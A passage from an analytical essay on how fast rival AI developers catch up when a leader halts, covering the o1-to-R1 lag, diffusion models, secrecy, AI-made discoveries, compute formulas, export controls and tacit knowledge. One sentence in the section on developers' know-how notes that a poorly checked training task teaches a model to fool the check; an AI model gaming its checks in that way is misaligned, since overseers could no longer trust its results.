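| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | Weights, but little about the method |
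| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Weights and a detailed account of the method |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | A detailed account of the method, but no weights |

DeepSeek reported an AIME score of 79.8% for R1, and Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5. Both companies had matched the result OpenAI announced 130 days earlier.

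The core of DeepSeek's method, as its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, is simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If four answers out of sixteen are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had not been specially trained on examples of long reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. The released R1 was first trained on a few thousand such examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable.

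Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) used a different formula from DeepSeek's to update the model, but it also compared each answer with the average of its group. Both companies rewarded the result rather than each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried an elaborate search through possible next steps, which many outsiders had guessed o1 relied on, and reported that it had failed. Moonshot did without it. Moonshot also trained its model on images and penalised overly long answers.

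### How independent were the followers?

OpenAI's Mark Chen congratulated DeepSeek that January on having "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. There is good evidence that it did. DeepSeek had published the scoring formula in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1, and by August was using it to train a model to write computer-checked proofs. The more general idea was older. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process.

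But neither company seems to have known how much it could gain. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made the model give its right answers more consistently, without much improving its underlying ability. A reader of that paper in early 2024 would have had little reason to spend heavily on the method. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, wrote in January 2025 that a co-founder had shown, more than a year before o1, that long written reasoning made a small model much better at arithmetic. Moonshot had put long inputs first because long outputs were slow and expensive, and it changed its priorities after o1 appeared.

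DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore had the idea, or most of it, and OpenAI supplied evidence that it was worth pursuing. The two labs then had to work out most of the method themselves. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Distillation could have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because o1's full reasoning was hidden and DeepSeek got most of the gain without any examples of reasoning to imitate.

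The 130 days are therefore a follower's lag rather than a gap between independent inventors. The two Chinese companies were much more independent of each other than of OpenAI, and they announced their first reasoning models four days apart. We would expect such near-simultaneous success after an "unlocking idea", though here the unlocking came mostly from OpenAI's results.

OpenAI had probably known for longer than the announcement suggests. In November 2023, Reuters reported that the company's Q\* project could solve some school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and that it resembled *STaR*. If the early results were convincing, only OpenAI had the evidence for about ten months, apart from what leaked.

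If OpenAI had halted this line of work before announcing o1, the delay would probably have been longer than four months. Nobody can say how much longer, but six to eighteen months seems a reasonable guess. DeepSeek already had the formula and finished a much stronger base model in December 2024, so somebody there would probably have tried the formula on that model before long. A halt in October 2024 would have caused a much shorter delay, because everyone had already seen that the approach worked.

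### An idea that waited five years

The history of image generators suggests that rivals need more than to hear of an idea to catch up. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described what we now call a diffusion model in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They gradually added noise to a picture until only noise was left, and trained a network to reverse the process step by step. The network could then start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

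Anyone could read the paper, but most researchers kept working with a rival method that gave sharper pictures. A convincing demonstration came only five years later, when Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that diffusion could match or beat that method on a standard test. Three large developers then produced diffusion models within five months of one another. In 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April, Google announced Imagen in May and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August.

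Computing power does not explain all of the wait, because an idea was also missing. Ho and colleagues trained their smaller model in under eleven hours on eight processor cores, though some methods work well only at large scale. They also needed a better training target than the one in the 2015 paper, but this was a modest idea that someone might have found much earlier if more people had been looking.

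*STaR* followed much the same pattern, appearing two and a half years before o1. In both cases a published idea attracted little investment until somebody got an impressive result from it. If this is typical, a company that halts before it has such a result can cause a real delay, even when the idea is already published. These cases also fit Clancy's worry about ideas whose importance nobody foresees, but they are weak evidence about how often that happens, because we remember neglected ideas that later succeeded and forget the many that deserved neglect.

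### What publication and secrecy change

Leading developers now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and the set of companies.

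Followers do not appear to have become slower as labs have grown more secretive. Meta took 23 months to release a match for GPT-3 with a detailed paper to work from, while DeepSeek matched o1 in four months without one. Far more money and talent had entered the field by then, so the comparison does not prove that secrecy is useless. But it suggests that a determined, well-funded follower can often work out a method once it knows that one exists.

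Publishing a recipe matters more to everyone else. Within days of DeepSeek's report, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, using less than $30 of computing. They could hardly have done this so quickly from OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek's account of its failures, including the search method, would also have saved other teams from repeating them.

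Secrecy can speed up rediscovery because academic scientists who have not heard that a rival succeeded will carry on with the same work. AI companies usually carry on even after hearing of a rival's success, and the news mostly encourages them. Hiding a success therefore delays rival companies more than hiding the details.

If a company explains that it halted a project because its model was becoming extremely good at breaking into computers, it tells every rival that the approach works. Saying nothing would gain more time against rivals who are not yet trying. But rivals who are already racing would have no reason to slow down, like the American physicists who did not know that Germany had given up on the bomb.

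The kind of help a halt removes also depends on who stops. The leading American developers mainly show others what is possible, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published more about how to build their models. A halt by an American leader would therefore deprive its closest rivals of early evidence of what is worth trying. University groups and smaller companies would lose instructions they could follow if DeepSeek halted, though this might hardly slow progress at the frontier.

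### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now make discoveries themselves, and two companies' systems can make the same one. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the conjecture is that two classes of problem, VP and VNP, are different. It is an algebraic version of the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

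Both proofs concern the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. They show that no method built from addition and multiplication can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, *n*. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the minimum numbers of steps they establish are

Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

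OpenAI: exp(c′ (log n)^(5/4))

where *c* and *c′* are positive constants. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both expressions eventually outgrow it, however large *k* is. Anthropic's result is the stronger one. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the time between the two postings at 3 hours and 47 minutes. Like the few hours between Bell's and Gray's filings, this is not the time between the discoveries. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before it posted anything. If that is right, OpenAI did not need Anthropic's proof, though Anthropic's announcement may well have prompted it to publish. Without Anthropic's date of discovery, we cannot calculate the gap between the discoveries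 or say who was first.

If OpenAI had halted this work, the proof would still have appeared when it did. If Anthropic had halted, OpenAI could have published its finished proof at any time. If both had halted, the delay might have been very long. People had been trying for 47 years, and the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. This case shows unusually clearly that a second company dropping out can matter much more than the first.

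Whitty notes that Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman both proved another old conjecture about permanents around 1980, using the same inequality from the 1930s. AI models learn from largely the same mathematical literature, so they may be even more likely to use the same tools. Simultaneous discovery still happened in this case, although Whitty expected in 2014 that computerised proof would make it rarer.

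The other case is less clear. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of a type that copies RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these systems, found in viruses that infect bacteria, was next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what the new system does.

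Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work there contained "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (Perfil, 2026) reports that researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022. If the two discoveries were independent, the gap between them could be as long as four years, even though the AI search took less than a day.

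It is hard to judge whether the discoveries were independent. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in Claude's finding than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

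*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some evidence that Claude's discovery was independent. The search records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The researchers also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that Claude noticed the pattern for itself, but does not establish how much people had steered the search towards a place where such a pattern was likely. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's.

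These cases show that AI-run research can produce multiples, or at least something close to them, but not how often it does. Journalists covered the first case because two companies published on the same day, and the second because somebody complained. As with Merton's list, nobody has counted the discoveries that had no match. The two companies also chose the same famous problem, which makes a match more likely than it would be for an obscure one.

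Faster research could still shorten the gaps. In the earlier race between five equal teams, the average gap between the first and second success was six months. If AI makes every team ten times as fast, the gap falls to about 18 days. But the teams may not all speed up together. Anthropic used an internal research version of Claude for its VP and VNP proof, and a rival without a comparable model would not have sped up. AI-run research could therefore shorten the gaps between the few companies with the best models while leaving everyone else further behind.

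## Does catching up wait for computing power?

A rival that knows how a frontier model works still needs enough compute to build one, most obviously for the final training run. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho assumes for illustration that this run takes three months. A follower that had as many chips as the leader and learned the full method on the day of the leader's release would then still finish three months later.

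Developers usually spend more compute on experiments than on the final run. They test a new method on small models and then on larger ones because many methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as an OpenAI researcher put it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Copying American methods evidently saves them only part of the work.

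The newest use of compute is running AI agents that do research. A company with more chips can run more agents, and the leader's agents are also better. In April 2026 Ho thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

But agents cannot replace experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee became 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It concluded that compute for experiments would probably become the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far extra research effort can make up for missing compute, but its two models gave conflicting answers.

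### Do better methods only work at scale?

A follower with few chips gains as much as the leader from a new method that helps small models as much as large ones. But if the method mainly helps large models, the follower needs a lot of compute to benefit from it, and perhaps even to find out that it works.

Researchers measure the benefit of a new method as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 10 means the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute.

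Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer and swapped one modern component at a time for an older one. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes since the LSTM, the main design before the Transformer, together improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

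They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that switching to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. These multiply to a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The gains from the first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

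If that is right, most of the measured progress in methods was available only to developers who kept buying more compute. But the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to roughly 100,000 times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues used for their largest LSTMs, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. They also ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

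In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated "compute-dependent" advances, which help mainly in large models, from "compute-independent" ones. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and, from published results, put its gain at 20 to 50 times. They classed two other advances, with gains of about 1.7 times each, as compute-independent: a better way of encoding word order and a way of keeping the numbers inside a model within a steady range.

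Sanderson and colleagues tested several advances on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the numbers set by training. Three compute-independent advances combined gave an efficiency gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one, where 1 means no change. Two compute-dependent advances made the smaller model much less efficient, at 0.67 and 0.52, but nearly broke even in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. They concluded that limits on hardware can slow progress but cannot stop it.

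These results only weakly support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither finished its training. The compute-dependent advances never helped. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent ones was half as large in the larger model, which suggests that it also depends on scale, but shrinks as scale increases.

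In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to invent 36 methods used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimates cover the experiments in each method's original paper. About half of the methods needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips.

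These findings are consistent if methods often take little compute to invent but much more to prove that they work. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests on large models. Among published methods that needed a significant amount of compute, the typical amount was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Large companies usually pay for the large-scale tests that show whether an idea works. If one of them halts before running its test, poorer rivals may already have the right idea on a list of fifty but lack the money to find out which one it is.

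### How long a poorer developer has to wait

A follower with too few chips can wait until the capability takes less compute to reach. In February 2026 Ho guessed that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If the leader trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, then at Ho's central rate a developer with 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model a year later, also in three months.

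In general, if the leader has *R* times the follower's compute and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

t = ln R / ln g

The table gives the wait for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute. The wait is shorter if the follower gets more chips in the meantime. The 20-fold rate is the overall guess in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

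| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Wait with no new chips | Wait if its compute triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 40 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | Earlier estimate for 2012–2023 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 12 months | 8 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's guess | 9 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 7 months | 6 months |

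The rate matters a lot, and nobody knows it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from twofold to 400-fold with one method, which the paper calls quite unreliable.

A follower can also catch up sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The formula gives a wait of a year, but DeepSeek took 130 days. OpenAI's real head start was probably longer than that, and reasoning was a new method with large early efficiency gains to find. The followers' scores were also strongest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

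After a halt, the formula is more likely to be too optimistic, because part of the measured fall in training compute comes from distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Because distillation requires an existing model to imitate, it cannot supply a capability that the leader stopped short of building.

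Scale-dependent methods could slow a small developer further. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the Gundlach study, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept adding compute, but only 155-fold for those whose compute stayed at a low 2017 level. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. At those rates, overcoming a tenfold disadvantage takes 23 months with growing compute and 43 months without it.

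This matters less for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the leaders were using a tenth of today's compute about 17 months ago. Any method that was useful to them then should be useful to the follower now.

The formula also implies that the number of possible rivals grows over time. At a tenfold annual rate, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute has to wait three years to catch up. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if costs keep falling, a single consumer chip might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, which would make limits on compute unworkable. A halt that depends on other developers lacking chips therefore becomes less effective each year.

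### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. Epoch measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
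| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Under the formula, these differences produce only short lags. At a tenfold yearly rate, Anthropic's smaller stock should put it two months behind OpenAI, and Google should be less than a month behind. But by August 2026 Anthropic was leading and Google was about five months behind. The estimate for SpaceXAI is closer, with a predicted lag of five months and a measured lag of six. So if one of the American leaders halted, a shortage of chips would hardly delay the others, and something other than compute must explain much of the order among them.

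Chinese companies have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), together they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. This is about one million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Anthropic alone was using more than all Chinese companies owned, and Google owned about five million. The Chinese total also has to cover every other use of AI chips in the country. Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

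The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch doubted in April that smuggling could amount to millions of chips. But in *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for its 1.9 gigawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts might be around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That would more than double China's total, though the estimate is almost a year newer than Epoch's and the chips may be of different kinds.

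### Do export controls lengthen the Chinese lag?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes gaps in these restrictions. They limited where a company could ship a chip, but a customer in Shenzhen could legally use one in Malaysia remotely. In 2026 Washington also allowed sales of the H200, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, but US conditions and Beijing's reluctance delayed purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

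Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Early in 2026 the head of Z.ai suggested that the gap with America might be widening. Both men have reason to stress the obstacles, but companies do not usually tell customers and investors that they are falling behind.

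The measured lag does not clearly support them. It has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not risen steadily, even though China's share of the world's compute has fallen. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Moonshot competed closely with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources" and that distillation contributed little. Epoch's series also starts after the controls did, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Ho thinks the lag has held steady because the overall compute gap probably has not changed much either.

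A steady lag under leaky controls is weak evidence of what would happen under strict ones, which may now be coming. In November 2026 the United States announced new rules that also cover overseas data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is no worse than some lags already measured.

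The waiting formula gives a rough idea of what strict enforcement could do. Halving a follower's compute adds 3.6 months to its wait if costs fall tenfold a year, and 7.6 months if they fall threefold. The lower figure would lengthen the usual Chinese lag by half. This seems a reasonable guess for the first year or two. Over a longer period, the controls give China more reason to make its own chips, according to experts who spoke to AFP for *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by early 2026, at least on paper.

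### Chips that pile up during a halt

A halted developer may keep buying chips, and this compute overhang can cancel part of the delay when it resumes. Suppose each year a developer's compute quadruples, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and better methods cut the compute it needs tenfold. Its effective compute then grows fortyfold a year. If it stops all research and training for a year but keeps buying chips, it comes back with four times the compute. That makes up for ln 4 / ln 40 of a year, or about 4.5 months, and leaves a delay of 7.5 months.

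The time lost depends heavily on what the developer halts. If it keeps doing research and stops only its large training runs, it loses little more than the time the next run takes. If it also stops buying chips, the full twelve months remain. If it buys half the chips it would need to quadruple its stock, the stock grows 2.5-fold and about nine months remain.

Forethought also suggests that a scale-dependent method that would save a factor of three today might save a factor of 100 when first tried on a much larger stock of chips. The larger the stock, the easier it is to notice that the method works. Stopping research while chips accumulate could therefore lead to faster discoveries later.

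AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for this pattern, in which an outside interruption is followed by a fast return to the old trend because inputs have improved. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and serious progress resumed only in 1963, when a car with a jet engine took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Even then, the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

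A later discussion under the same title, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, added a possible second case. Treaties limited the great powers' navies between the world wars. The American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, later grew in a way that looks like catching up, but the other great powers' fleets did not.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, the rules for recombinant DNA research remained stricter after the 1974 pause than before it. Investors and skilled people leave a field that they expect to stay closed. The input may also stop improving if the developers of the halted technology were its main buyers. This is more of a concern for AI than it was for car racing, because AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, while car racers bought almost none of the world's jet engines.

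These reasons apply much better to a long ban than to a company's six-month pause, during which the company still has its staff, its paying customers and the chips it has already ordered. The historical search is therefore good evidence against a sudden leap after a ban of many years, but weak evidence about a short halt. One reader objected on AI Impacts' blog that AI may differ from the other technologies because compute keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier developers pause.

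A halt's effect on chip supply also depends on how many developers stop and for how long. OpenAI was using about 9% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, so if it stopped ordering, chip makers would be barely affected and other buyers could take the chips. If every frontier developer stopped for years, chip makers would lose some of their biggest customers and would probably build fewer factories. An overhang is therefore most likely after a short halt by one company.

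## Does catching up wait for know-how that is not written down?

A developer can have the right idea and enough chips and still fail because it lacks necessary skills that nobody has written down. This tacit knowledge is hard to study because the people who have it often cannot describe it. The best-known study of it followed scientists trying to copy a laser.

### Copying a laser

The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at ordinary air pressure, which gives it more power than earlier gas lasers. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 and announced it in January 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the basic version could build another in a few days.

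In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or phoned someone with a working laser, or had exchanged staff. Four of the 12 main transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved people working temporarily at another laboratory. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

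Secrecy was part of the problem, because the laboratories were competing. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But often the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component called a capacitor on the bench, and the wire from it would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

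Builders could also worry about details that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found them impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

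Collins admits that he chose a case in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see. Even there, the need for it seems to have delayed the laboratories by months rather than decades. According to a footnote, a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, apparently on their own. If the Canadians had halted, such a laser might have arrived only about six months later.

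### Could a technology be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they called the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb largely wrong. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but the practical skill of designing bombs exists only in people, and it would be lost if they died without training successors. A later generation could rebuild the bomb only by relearning much of what the first one knew.

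According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the basic idea of the atomic bomb was in place by early 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The first plans were for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

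Forty years later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it was within 25% of the measured result. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook but could not. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about 50 to 70 fully experienced designers.

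Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb found it hard. Even with a design supplied by their spies, the Soviets took slightly longer than the Americans had. The British took longer still, despite their wartime experience. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a successfully tested design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

MacKenzie concedes several weaknesses in this evidence. The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, because a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. The countries that copied the bomb also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the years they took do not show how long the design alone would have taken. And the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that newcomers lack essential skills. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did fail its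 first two tests even though its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but it had deliberately tried a new kind of design.

There is also evidence that outsiders can get far with published sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, designed one using only unclassified information. But they did not have to build it, and the Los Alamos staff had found that most of the difficulty was in building a bomb.

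Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Buying machines is not always enough, though. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme, but in 1991, after about 15 years, it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

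Dennis seems right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The rest of the uninvention argument depends on everyone stopping for a very long time. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of skill as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside its materials and institutions.

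An AI developer that stops work on a capability for a few months would lose very little know-how. If 15% of a team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 85% remains after one year, 44% after five and 20% after ten. The people who stay would also keep practising most of the same skills on other models. For example, a company that stops training models to attack computers would probably still train them to write software.

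AI also differs from the bomb in that a finished model is easy to copy. Anyone who has its weights can run it without knowing how its developer trained it, so losing that know-how offers little protection unless the developer also deletes every copy. Halting the project before the model is finished offers more protection, because the developer never gains the last part of the know-how. Nobody has solved the remaining problems yet, so rivals cannot hire someone who has.

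### What AI developers know how to do

Meta documented this kind of skill unusually well in 2022, when it published a paper and a logbook about training OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3. The run used 992 chips and lasted about two months. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. At times the model suddenly got worse, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued training with smaller adjustments. They had no formula for how far back to go or how small to make the adjustments.

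Software has since taken over part of this work. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a 54-day period in which a training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because automatic systems handled nearly all the failures. At the end of that year, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model without having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

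DeepSeek also explained how it had done much of V3's arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which saves time and memory but can ruin a training run through rounding errors. Talisman writes in *When the Commons Disappears* that this was the first public account of the method at frontier scale, and that anyone with enough compute could reproduce it. The claim about reproducing it may be too optimistic, given how much the published accounts of the TEA laser left out.

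Developers also need to know how to choose data and build training tasks. They must decide which text to discard, how much code to include and when to introduce harder material. A reinforcement learning task needs a check that the model can pass only by doing the work, because otherwise training teaches the model to fool the check.

Some of this know-how is for sale. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell training tasks, including imitation websites where models can practise shopping or ordering food. These sites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for a company that can afford a frontier training run. But a buyer still has to know which tasks are worth having, and sellers may not yet offer any for a new capability.

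### People who carry it

Former employees can take a lot of know-how with them. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a year they had trained their own large language model. Elon Musk's xAI, which hired people from OpenAI and Google, launched in July 2023 and 19 months later released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of its time.

But a company can hire experienced people and still not catch up. Meta recruited researchers from its rivals in the summer of 2025, some for enormous sums, and a year later its best model was still about six months behind. Meta might have been further behind without them.

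Staff also move in both directions. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but that the leading companies also attract people from poorer rivals and universities. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. In normal times, these moves may therefore help the leaders as much as the followers.

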